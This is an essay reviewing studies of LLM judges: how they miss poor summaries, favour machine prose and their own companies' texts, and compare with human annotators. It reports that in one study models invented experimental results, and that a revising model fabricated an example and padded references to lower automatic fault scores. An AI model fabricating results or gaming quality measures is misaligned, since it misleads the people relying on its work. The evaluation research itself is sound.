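Developers of summarising systems mostly want to find the few bad summaries among many good ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this on SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Three developers of summarising systems and a group of crowdworkers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers used the developers' scores as the reference and counted a score of 3 or lower as poor.

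| Criterion | Poor summaries | GPT-4, precision | GPT-4, recall | Crowdworkers, precision | Crowdworkers, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Consistency | 9.6% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 missed more than half of the summaries with poor coherence or fluency, but its overall agreement with the developers would not show this. Out of 1,000 summaries, about 71 would have poor fluency. GPT-4 would flag about 59 summaries, including about 31 of the 71 poor ones, and miss the other 40. It would agree with the developers on 93% of the 1,000 summaries, the same rate as a judge that passed every summary.

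GPT-4's flags were still informative. A summary that it flagged for fluency or consistency was about seven times as likely to be poor as one picked at random, and a summary flagged for coherence or relevance was about twice as likely. A developer could therefore use GPT-4 to choose which summaries to read first, but could not assume that the unflagged ones were good.

The crowdworkers did little better than chance, with precision close to the share of poor summaries on every criterion and slightly below it for consistency. The models had the same definitions of the criteria as the human raters, so better instructions don't explain their advantage. Checking consistency means comparing every statement with the article, and the crowdworkers may have done this less thoroughly, though the study did not test why they did badly. These results don't apply to all crowdworkers, since in *LLMs as Span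 Annotators*, workers who had passed a test made errors about as often as the models did.

Some models scored below the crowdworkers in Li, Wu and colleagues' table, although the paper says that every model beat them. On coherence, the crowdworkers had an average F1 of 0.50 across good and poor summaries, and Mistral's 8x7B model had 0.45. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to judge text, also scored slightly below the crowdworkers.

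The models often failed to detect that a summary just copied the start of the article. They also did not always apply the criteria separately. GPT-4, for instance, lowered some coherence scores because of capitalisation, when the developers had considered only how the sentences fitted together. The developers also made mistakes. In 5% of the fluency examples the researchers reviewed, they had accepted summaries with spelling errors that the models detected.

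All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but SummEval's ratings have been public since 2021, so a model could score high partly because its training data included them.

### Panels of judges

A panel averages the scores of several judges. Earlier work on short factual questions found that several cheap models together agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did alone. Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether this also held for summaries. Their strong panel was GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet, and their weaker panel was GPT-3.5 Turbo, Prometheus 2 and the Mistral model. The table gives F1 on the poor summaries.

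| Criterion | Best strong model alone | Strong panel | Best weaker model alone | Weaker panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

A panel of judges helps if its members are usually right and make different mistakes. If three judges each catch 70% of poor summaries, independently of one another, at least two of them will catch a given poor summary 78% of the time. If each catches only 40%, the figure falls to 35%, so a majority vote misses more poor summaries than a single judge would.

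The strong models had different weaknesses. GPT-4 was too hard on very short summaries, Llama tended to call long ones irrelevant, and Claude sometimes gave summaries low consistency scores for lacking a central theme. A panel can correct such mistakes because the other two members usually don't make them. The gains were only two or three points, partly because a panel can't correct mistakes that all its members make, such as overlooking copied text.

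Most of the improvement came from expanding the panel from one model to three. The researchers also report scores for the best panel of each size, but these are probably too high because they picked the best panels using the same summaries on which they report the scores. For panels of three, they had 56 possible combinations of the eight models to choose from. Some of the best panels included a cheap model, but all had at least one of the three strong models.

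### Stories that all score five out of five

Machines wrote all the summaries in SummEval. A judge that has to compare human and machine writing may also favour one kind. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum, and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 each. Without knowing who had written the stories, 115 people scored them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Llama 3.3 70B, which had written none of the stories, did the same. The table gives average scores for some of the qualities.

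| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People rated the two sets of stories similarly. The only statistically significant differences were in elaboration and authenticity, and both favoured the AI stories. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a 5 on six of them.

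The judge favoured AI stories by an average of 0.40 points across the 11 qualities, while people favoured them by 0.14. Tutone and colleagues describe this as a strong bias, but for overall creativity the judge's gap of 0.10 was no larger than the human gap of 0.11. The more basic problem was that the judge gave nearly everything top marks. It gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, so those scores can't be used to find the dull ones.

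The judge's prompt may have contributed to this. It defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, and a story can show clear evidence of creativity without being outstanding.

The judge's scores for human stories varied more, but they correlated poorly with people's scores (rank correlations were 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise). Each story had only about two human ratings, though, so the human averages were imprecise and even a good judge could not have matched them closely.

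Translation may also have hidden some differences between the human and AI stories. All but ten of the readers were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who chose Italian read those stories in a model's wording.

### Experts who prefer the human version

Experts did prefer human drafts to AI drafts in *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. The study recruited 105 people with experience of writing papers on AI. They compared pairs of unlabelled drafts on topics they knew and chose the one that would be the better starting point for a researcher. AI drafts won 208 of 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts, or 23%. Human drafts also ranked first on coverage of the literature, support for claims,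 structure and suggestions for research.

LLM judges without special preparation produced rankings that had a correlation of only 0.467 with the experts' rankings. They did especially badly on structure and research suggestions. Zhao and colleagues then gave a judge examples of earlier expert decisions on similar topics, along with research gaps that people had identified. The correlation rose to about 0.79, comparable to the agreement between experts. If these correlations compare the ten entries on the leaderboard, both are very uncertain, because moving one or two systems in a ranking would change them considerably.

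*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, found a clearer preference for machine prose. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from well-regarded research papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges compared each original with its replacement in both orders, to cancel out position bias. They preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge.

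Using a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, made this worse. The researchers had GPT-5.6 write instructions for producing a rubric for each missing section, and with these rubrics the AI version won every time. The rubrics tended to list every claim, method and result the section could mention, so a model that tried to fit the whole paper into its introduction scored well, while a human author who had left things out on purpose lost points.

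### Rubrics learned from expert writing

Li, Jin and colleagues then searched for instructions that would produce better rubrics. They scored human and AI versions of the same sections and showed a model the cases where the AI version scored higher. The model revised the instructions to raise the human versions' scores relative to the AI versions', and the researchers repeated the process seven times. They used only 52 sections, from eight papers for the search and five held-out papers for checking the result. On the held-out papers, the human sections initially scored 4.2 points below the AI sections, but scored 2.8 points above them with the best instructions. The new rubrics gave more credit for choosing the right details and staying within the section's purpose.

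The researchers chose the rubrics because they favoured human text, so the reversal alone doesn't prove that the judge had learned to recognise good writing rather than signs of AI authorship. The researchers had told the model to avoid superficial signs, and one of their checks suggests that this partly worked. Human sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when they came from papers with high-quality writing, but by only 0.37 when the writing was low-quality. A rubric that only detected human authorship should have favoured both about equally.

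Another of their results suggests that a learned rubric mainly catches the faults of the model it was developed against. The researchers used the first set of rubrics to train a writing model, a version of Qwen, and then developed a second set against the partly trained writer. That writer scored only 7.0 on the second set, where human text counted as 10. But seven of the nine models without this training scored above 10, with GPT-5.6 at 11.5, so most AI writers again outscored the human authors. On a third set, all the AI writers scored below 10.

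The results also depended on which model was the judge. With the learned rubrics, stronger judges rated human text above AI text on stories and Wikipedia articles, but a smaller Qwen model still preferred the AI text.

When Meta announced this work in September 2026, Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem". The technology site Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that the supporting evidence included only 38 human judgments. The researchers made these judgments themselves, without knowing which model had written which version. They preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers, and in 19 of 20 on stories. A result this lopsided is unlikely to be luck, but it shows only that the developers preferred this particular model's writing after training.

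None of the 38 judgments compared an AI section with the human original. The researchers assumed that the originals were better because they came from good papers. This is plausible, especially since experts strongly preferred human literature reviews, but some of the AI sections may have been better. Without a human comparison, nobody knows how many of the judges' choices were mistakes.

The LessWrong post *on slop 1* compares human passages with a model's rewritten versions. The only human reader was the post's author, who didn't know which was which and preferred the human text in 90% of cases. An LLM judge preferred it in 5%. The author had also used a model to pick the best of five versions of a paragraph and found the winner worse than the original. Choosing among many versions can work with a better judge, as it did with the reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on writers'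 edits.

### A judge's own writing and familiar prose

A model acting as judge might prefer machine prose because it recognises its own work, because it favours any prose that resembles its own, or because machine prose shares some other trait, such as greater detail. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that models have preferred their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners, but any of these reasons could explain that result. Telling the reasons apart requires several judges and several writers.

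Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as both writers and judges. Each company's model wrote a text for each of 30 briefs, such as an essay on Brexit or a report on sleep deprivation, and the judges scored the texts from 0 to 10. A judge may score its own company's texts highly because it scores all texts highly or because those texts are good. Popov therefore predicted each score from how highly the judge scored texts in general and how highly the other judges scored the same writer. The table gives the difference between the actual score and the prediction. Its last column covers a separate test, in which Popov put an AI model's name or a person's name in the filename.

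| Judge | Extra points for its own company's texts | Effect of an AI name instead of a human name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | −0.13 |

GPT and Gemini favoured texts from their own companies' models, but Claude scored its own company's lower than expected. The higher scores don't show that GPT or Gemini recognised its own work. Each may have given high scores to the style it had learned to write in, whoever wrote the text. The scores also don't measure how well models can identify AI-written text when asked.

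Judges can also prefer machine prose that they didn't write. In Tutone and colleagues' experiment, Llama favoured stories by five other models. In Meta's test, the AI sections won most comparisons in every combination of writer and judge, including when Claude judged GPT's work and when GPT judged Claude's. Judges' recognition of their own text can't explain these cases, though it may strengthen the preference in others.

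A preference for familiar text fits these results better. Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the words less well. The judge gave less predictable stories lower scores on all 11 qualities, even originality and novelty, which one would expect to go with unpredictability. But people also tended to score unpredictable stories slightly lower, so some of this preference may come from a general liking for clear prose. The AI and human stories also differed in other ways, so the correlation can't show that predictability itself raised the scores.

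The judge also seemed to assess creativity more narrowly than people did. Its creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration, meaning rich detail, and were unrelated to its scores for surprise. People's creativity scores were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. Meta's first rubrics had a similar weakness because they rewarded sections for covering more. In Meta's early tests without a length limit, the models' sections were up to three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores. A preference for detail and coverage would favour AI text even if the judge had no bias towards its style.

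### Papers with invented results

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that a preference for machine prose affected simulated peer review. The researchers had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. To save time, the models predicted the results of their experiments instead of running them. DeepSeek-R1 then played the reviewers and the area chair, who sums up the reviews.

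The AI papers received higher overall scores than human papers on the same topic in 66% of comparisons, and lower scores in 26%. Human reviewers did not share this preference. The human papers reported real experiments, while the AI papers' results were invented, though a reader with only the manuscript might not have been able to tell.

Li, Gu and colleagues trace the preference partly to style. The simulated reviewers favoured concise, complex prose with a varied vocabulary, which was typical of the AI papers. Even after several revisions, they kept giving low scores to some human papers that discussed subjects such as risk and fairness, although human readers considered these papers valuable. Because DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the AI papers, the main experiment can't show whether the reviewers favoured DeepSeek's writing in particular or AI writing in general.

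### The effect of a name

A judge's score can also depend on the text's apparent author. In an earlier experiment, Popov used four texts he had written, including an account of junior chess in Wales and a sample exam answer. He presented each under six filenames: one neutral, two with people's names (Sergey and Chen) and three with model names (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). The same three judges scored every combination 152 times.

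Compared with the neutral name and Sergey, an AI name lowered GPT's scores by an average of 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12. Effects on individual texts were much larger and went in both directions. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. A filename changed Claude's score for a single text by at most 0.85 points, almost half the difference between its average scores for the best and worst texts.

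In the later experiment with AI-written texts, all three judges gave slightly lower scores to texts with AI names than to those with human names. The texts in the other studies had no names on them, so labels can't explain why judges preferred AI prose there. Identifying the AI texts would probably have reduced that preference slightly.

The effect of a name also depends on how the text reaches the judge. Popov had to write the filename into the prompt because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. In a small check with Claude and the exam answer, Claude's own name raised the score by 0.69 points when the filename was in the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 when Claude opened the text as a file. An editor couldn't correct a particular score by subtracting the average effect of a name. Removing names before the judge sees the text is more reliable.

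### Where judges agree with people

LLM judges' overall scores sometimes match people's fairly well. Li, Gu and colleagues tested the LLM reviewer they later used in their simulation on 50 accepted and 50 rejected ICLR papers. Its scores correlated with the human reviewers' at 0.50, and it predicted the decision correctly 73.7% of the time, compared with about half for random guessing. They had left out papers with middling scores, which would have been the hardest to decide. LLM judges have also agreed well with people on scores for whole translations and on comparisons of chatbot answers.

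These results are compatible with a strong preference for machine prose. Suppose a judge's scores correlate perfectly with experts' scores among human papers and among AI papers, but the judge adds two points to every AI paper. A test that contains only human papers, as the ICLR test of 100 papers did, would not reveal the extra points. A conference could try such a judge on past submissions, find that it agreed well with human reviewers, and then see it favour AI-written papers as soon as people began to submit them.

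## Recognising AI authorship compared with recognising poor quality

LLM judges often prefer machine prose, yet the newest models are very good at recognising it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 whether a person or an AI had written a text. Newer models did much better. They aren't necessarily as good at finding weak passages, because a text can be recognisably machine-written and still be good.

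### Prose and ideas

The researchers asked about a text's prose and its ideas separately, since one can come from a person and the other from a model. Each model read one document at a time, without web access or other texts for comparison, and estimated how much of the prose and how much of the ideas came from AI. The researchers counted an estimate of at least 0.5 as a verdict of AI. The main sample had 860 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews.

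A model's overall accuracy is the share of documents for which it got both verdicts right, with the four combinations of human and AI work weighted equally. Tossing a coin for each verdict would score 25%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 27%. GPT-5, the newest model used as a judge in Shaib and colleagues' slop study, scored 51%. GPT-5.2 scored 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 91%.

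The table compares Fable 5.2 with another recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, and gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Who wrote the prose | Who had the ideas | Documents | Fable 5.2, prose | Fable 5.2, ideas | Argon, prose | Argon, ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 229 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Person | AI | 50 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 30.0 |
| AI | AI | 287 | 96.5 | 89.2 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
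| AI | Person | 294 | 81.2 | 99.3 | 76.9 | 98.0 |

Most of Fable 5.2's mistakes about prose were on human texts that a model had rewritten or polished. The test counts all of these as AI prose, although the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words, so some of the mistakes depend on how much editing makes a text count as AI prose. Argon usually failed to recognise AI ideas in human prose, perhaps because it treated the prose as evidence that the ideas were human too. That result comes from only 50 stories, but they make up a quarter of the overall score.

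The strongest models almost never labelled human prose as AI-written. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini 4 Carbon mislabelled one, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol mislabelled about ten each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper open model, mislabelled about 200. The researchers did not run Fable 5.2 on this larger set because of the cost.

Many of these texts were public, so the models could have seen them in training. Desai and colleagues therefore also used 1,000 American news articles published after the release of every model they tested on them. The detector Pangram classified 812 of these articles as human-written, and the four strongest models classified 0.5% to 5% of those 812 differently. Some of these differences may be Pangram's mistakes, since nobody independently checked who had written the articles.

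### The evidence the models gave

The models had to list the features that influenced their verdict, quote a passage for each, and explain why it pointed to a person or an AI. The researchers compared the explanations from Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon on about 2,850 documents. They counted two items as shared if both made the same point, even when the models had quoted different passages. The results therefore measure how far the models' reasons agreed, and can't be compared with an F1 for marked spans. The ranges cover the three pairs of models.

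| | Prose | Ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the same verdict | 96–97% | 97–98% |
| Agreement on the points cited (F1) | 0.74–0.81 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Shared points interpreted the same way | 84–88% | 63–76% |
| Agreement on the deciding points (F1) | 0.63–0.68 | 0.54–0.64 |

The models mostly identified the same points but agreed less on which mattered most. Some of the agreement may come from points that fit many texts, such as a cautious tone. Opus 5.5 also decided which points matched, although it had written some of the explanations itself. Two people checked up to 32 documents and accepted most of its decisions, but they reviewed its groupings rather than making their own.

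Many of the reasons the models gave fit earlier research on AI writing. The models cited hedging as a sign of AI prose, explicit morals and generic recommendations as signs of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Desai and colleagues selected these matches as illustrations, so the matches don't show what proportion of the cited features are reliable signs.

A model's stated reason may also have had little effect on its verdict. Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date from before the spread of LLMs as its reason for judging a document human-written. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, the verdicts of Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon each changed no more often than when the same prompt was run again. A model's explanation of why it marked a passage could be equally unreliable.

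### Signs of AI that are not faults

Some features that identify AI writing are good ones. In a second test, the models had to name the company whose model had written a text. Opus 5.5 and Argon recognised Claude's opinion articles partly by their accurate real-world detail, and GPT's news articles partly by their mentions of gaps in the evidence. But the models recognised Gemini's writing partly by its clichés and invented quotations, which most editors would want to remove.

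Weak writing can also be a sign of a human author. One of the texts was a poem about a butterfly whose beauty makes it lonely. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed the idea to a person, partly because of the poem's "unexplained, quick resolution", which an editor might mark as a flaw.

Authorship is also easier to test than quality because there is a correct answer for each text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had people sort 300 articles into human and AI writing. The majority vote of five people who often used LLMs for writing was wrong about only one article, though people who rarely used LLMs did poorly. The editors in the slop study, by contrast, barely agreed on which texts were slop.

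Models wrote all 250 texts in the slop study, so a judge that recognised AI writing perfectly and treated it as slop would have flagged every text, good or bad.

The newest models detect patterns that GPT-5 often missed, but they would mark slop more accurately only if they also counted those patterns as faults. Claude Opus 4.8 identified who had written the prose in 81% of Desai and colleagues' sample. Yet when it judged sections of research papers for Meta, it usually preferred the AI version to the human original.

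### Weak reasoning in research papers

A better test of quality would look for defects that matter regardless of who wrote the text. *Science or Slop?* attempts this for research papers, where each paragraph may read well even if the parts don't support one another. Its benchmark, SciSlopBench, pairs 390 AI-written papers with human papers on similar problems. FARS, an automated research system, wrote 143 of the AI papers, and the other 247 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research done mainly by AI.

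The researchers measure six faults, each as a proportion, such as the share of sentences that repeat earlier text. The last column shows the percentage of pairs in which the AI paper had the worse score, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | What counts as a fault | AI paper identified |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | A section, table or figure that no other section mentions | 90.5% |
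| Figure exposition | Results or explanatory text crowded into a diagram of the method | 80.9% |
| Citation isolation | A citation that the text does not relate to other work | 79.3% |
| Evidence gap | Results without a single concrete example | 76.4% |
| Macro redundancy | A sentence that largely repeats an earlier section | 72.3% |
| Argument graph | A claim that comes before the context that supports it | 58.6% |

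The combined score identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs. Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text's words are to a language model, did so in 68.7%, and the better of two AI reviewers in 68.5%. Both reviewers ran on small models from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison does not show that the combined score beats current models.

The most successful measure counts missing cross-references, which are only an indirect sign of weak reasoning. The measure based on the order of claims and support is closer to the reasoning, but it did little better than guessing. Some of the difference in cross-references could also come from how the researchers prepared the papers. They read the human papers from their source files but had to reconstruct 229 of the AI papers from PDFs, which may have lost some references.

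The pairs also confound authorship with quality. Leading venues had accepted all the human papers, whereas Agents4Science accepted only 48 of its 247 submissions. A measure that detected poor papers but not AI writing could therefore have done well.

To separate the two, the researchers scored 1,177 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2025. They converted each paper's combined score into an estimated probability that AI had written it. The estimate averaged about 26% for papers that reviewers rated 2 out of 10 and 12% for papers rated 9. Rejected papers also tended to have worse scores than accepted ones in all nine years. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the measures must also capture something about human-written papers.

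Among 691 submissions to ICLR 2026, papers with worse scores also received lower ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution. But these are correlations across papers. Careful researchers may both do better work and refer to their tables more often, in which case adding mentions of the tables to a weak paper would not improve the research.

### Lower scores without better papers

The revision experiments in *Science or Slop?* show that a model can easily lower such scores without repairing the paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 revised the AI papers for three rounds under different instructions. The researchers then added up how far the average score on each measure was from the human average, in either direction.

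| Revision method | Total distance from human averages |
|---|---|
| No revision | 1.78 |
| General request to improve the paper | 1.68 |
| Review by another model, then revision | 1.48 |
| General request in the editing program Claude Code | 1.40 |
| List of the detected faults, with advice on repairing them | 2.31 |
| SciSlopHarness, which also checks every change | 0.52 |

When the model received a list of detected faults, it overcorrected. It removed a repeated sentence along with four citations, and filled one conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures. It also added an example about a falling rubber ball to a paper that lacked examples, although the ball appeared nowhere in the manuscript or the experiment's records. All these changes improved the scores for individual faults.

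SciSlopHarness gives the editing model a similar list, but a second model checks each change against the original paper and the experiment's records, and restores the old text if those sources don't support the change. In the conclusion that had filled up with references, SciSlopHarness added only one reference, to a table supporting a claim about robustness. When the records contained no example, it added an acknowledgement that the paper's claims were based on aggregate results.

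The final distance from the human average was 63% smaller than for Claude Code, the next best method. Part of that advantage arose because only SciSlopHarness could edit images and because a paper that stated it had no examples received half credit. Counting only cross-references, repetition and citations, the distance is still 53% smaller. But being close to the human average does not prove that a reader would find the paper better.

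In a separate test, a version without the checking step came closer to the human averages than the full method did, with a distance of 0.11 compared with 0.17. But in 23% of its rounds, that version failed checks meant to protect content such as numbers and citations, while the full method never did. A person who asks a model to repair marked passages therefore has to check the repairs, because a second round of marking may miss an invented example.

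### Counting surface patterns

In SlopBench, Roongta and colleagues studied simpler signs of slop in everyday writing. Eighteen models wrote emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages for 112 tasks, with up to ten attempts at each. The score combines four measures: exceeding the requested length, starting repeated attempts with the same five words, writing paragraphs of similar length, and using stock constructions such as "circle back" more often than people do.

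Kimi K2.6 had the best (lowest) score, 21.1, and Mistral Large the worst, 40.6. The score combines four measures, using weights the researchers chose. When they tried 500 other sets of weights, Mistral Large was still the worst in 97% of them and Kimi still the best in 58%, but none gave the same full ranking.

Three further checks also failed to confirm the ranking. In the first, visitors to a website saw two anonymous texts for the same task and picked the sloppier one. If visitors disliked what SlopBench counts, models with higher slop scores should have had clearly worse ratings. The correlation was in the expected direction but very weak, at −0.12 (95% interval −0.55 to 0.37). There were too few votes to show much either way. A simulation in which all the models were equally sloppy produced nearly as much variation in the ratings as the real votes did.

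Pangram correctly classified all 18 texts that the researchers sent it as 100% AI-generated, so its results could not be used to rank the models or to identify the worst text.

The last check measured lexical diversity, or how varied a text's vocabulary is. The researchers had considered low diversity a possible sign of slop, but text from all 18 models had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in all four kinds of writing. Many of the human texts were short tweets and chat messages, which may have distorted the comparison, but the difference also appeared in emails of similar length.

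Some well-known signs of AI writing were also missing. The typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. Only the long dash was much more common in every kind of writing, at 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words depending on the model, compared with almost none in the human texts. The human texts were older and mostly informal, so some of this difference may reflect typing habits. Dashes can help identify a text as AI-written, but few readers would object to a sentence just because it contains one.

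Repeated openings varied most between models and influenced the ranking most. Neither a person who receives a single email nor a judge that reads one text at a time can notice that the same model begins nine other drafts the same way, so the judge would have no passage to mark for this kind of slop.

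## People and models marking errors together

A model that misses some errors and raises false alarms can still save a person time, if the person deletes the false marks and finds the errors the model missed. Translation researchers have tested this by giving annotators texts in which a model has already marked errors. The main risk is that annotators accept the model's marks without checking them. Two annotators who do this will agree perfectly, even if the marks are wrong.

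### Correcting GPT-4's marks

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, to check English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 contest. There were 207 short segments, each with 13 translations, one of them by a human translator. Annotators used the ESA scheme, which has scores from 0 to 100. In the assisted version of the scheme, GPT-4 marked errors first, and annotators could delete or change its marks and add their own before choosing a score. Two different groups did the assisted version, and about 30% of the annotators repeated their work two months later.

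| | Unaided | With GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between one annotator's scores, two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |

GPT-4 alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment, so most of the extra marks were ones it had made and people had left in place. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, mainly because there were more marks. The time per segment fell by only about 10%.

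The study's best-known figure, a 24% cut in the budget, comes from a separate calculation. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of segments, and annotators added none to nearly nine-tenths of those. Zouhar and colleagues calculated that skipping that 24% would have reversed the order of only one pair of translation systems. The saving is therefore useful for ranking systems, but a list of errors would lack the ones that only the annotators found.

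### Whether the annotators just accepted the marks

The researchers checked in several ways whether annotators accepted GPT-4's marks blindly. Annotators edited the marks as often at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not grow careless, though they could have been too trusting from the start. The researchers also planted nonsense in some translations, such as "the meeting squirrels are never", and left it unmarked. Annotators with GPT-4's help marked 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for those without. After seeing such a segment, annotators with help accepted 73% of GPT-4's marks, down from 84% just before.

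These checks show that people kept reading the unmarked text, at least closely enough to notice obvious errors, but not whether they deleted GPT-4's false marks. Better evidence comes from experts who had marked the same translations without seeing GPT-4's suggestions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the assisted scores and about 0.24 with the unaided ones. Accuracy therefore seems to have risen slightly, but much less than agreement did.

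Annotators probably agreed more in large part because they started from the same marks. When the researchers calculated scores from the marked errors, the correlation between annotators rose from 0.33 to 0.67, which they attribute to GPT-4's marks. They put more trust in the scores that annotators chose themselves, but seeing the same marks can influence those too. The assisted annotators also ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first, and that system came first by GPT-4's own marks too. Zouhar and colleagues warn of this bias and advise against using assisted marks to test automatic judges.

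### Revising a person's marks or a model's

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators delete false marks and whether it matters who made the first marks. Eighteen professional translators marked errors in news translations from WMT23 under the more detailed MQM scheme, with three working independently on each translation. Two automatic systems, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini 1.0 Pro, also marked each translation. The translators then revised their own marks, another person's or an automatic system's, without knowing whose they were. The table shows their changes for Chinese-to-English as percentages of the number of first marks.

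| Who made the first marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | 10.9% | 7.8% | 81.3% | 30.1% |
| Another person | 25.3% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| An automatic system | 28.7% | 23.3% | 48.0% | 173.8% |

Annotators deleted or changed more than half of the automatic marks, so they were not just accepting them. They also found many new errors when they rechecked their own work, which suggests that a single human pass misses a lot. The English-to-German results were similar.

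For one document in each language pair, the researchers added false error marks at random places where none of the three people had found an error. On average, annotators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 24.8% in English-to-German. Annotators differed greatly, and one kept 78.8%. A model's false alarms are probably more plausible than random marks, so people may accept them more often.

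Riley and colleagues tested whether revision improved the marks by measuring agreement between people who had not seen each other's work. In Chinese-to-English translation, character-level F1 rose from 0.31–0.32 between first marks to 0.36–0.37 between revised ones. Copying can't explain this rise, because nobody contributed to both sides of a comparison.

To test whether automatic marks helped, the researchers then compared annotators' work with a reference set of marks that people had made and revised without automatic help. In almost every comparison, annotators who started from automatic marks came closer to this reference than those who started from scratch. They also took 12% less time in Chinese-to-English and 2% less in English-to-German. However, they had already marked the same translations once from scratch, so familiarity with the texts may account for some of the improvement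 and the time saved.

People in this study initially marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems, whereas in the ESA experiment GPT-4 marked more than three times as many as the unaided annotators. Both studies used the same GPT-4 prompting method on WMT23 translations, so the difference probably comes mostly from the annotators and their instructions. A model adds fewer marks when the annotator is more thorough.

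A model can find more errors than an ordinary annotator and still leave most errors for a person to find. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), WMT's standard human annotations covered 21% of the errors that highly skilled translators found. Two automatic systems, one of them a GPT-4o version of the same prompting method, covered 33% to 44%.

### Tasks where suggestions do more harm

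People may rely on a model's suggestions more when there is no clear right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers sort excerpts from community discussions into themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each excerpt, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B and some without. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved the majority labels significantly towards the model's. The models' measured performance rose when the researchers used these labels as the reference. Judgments about slop could easily shift in the same way, because editors already disagree about them so much.

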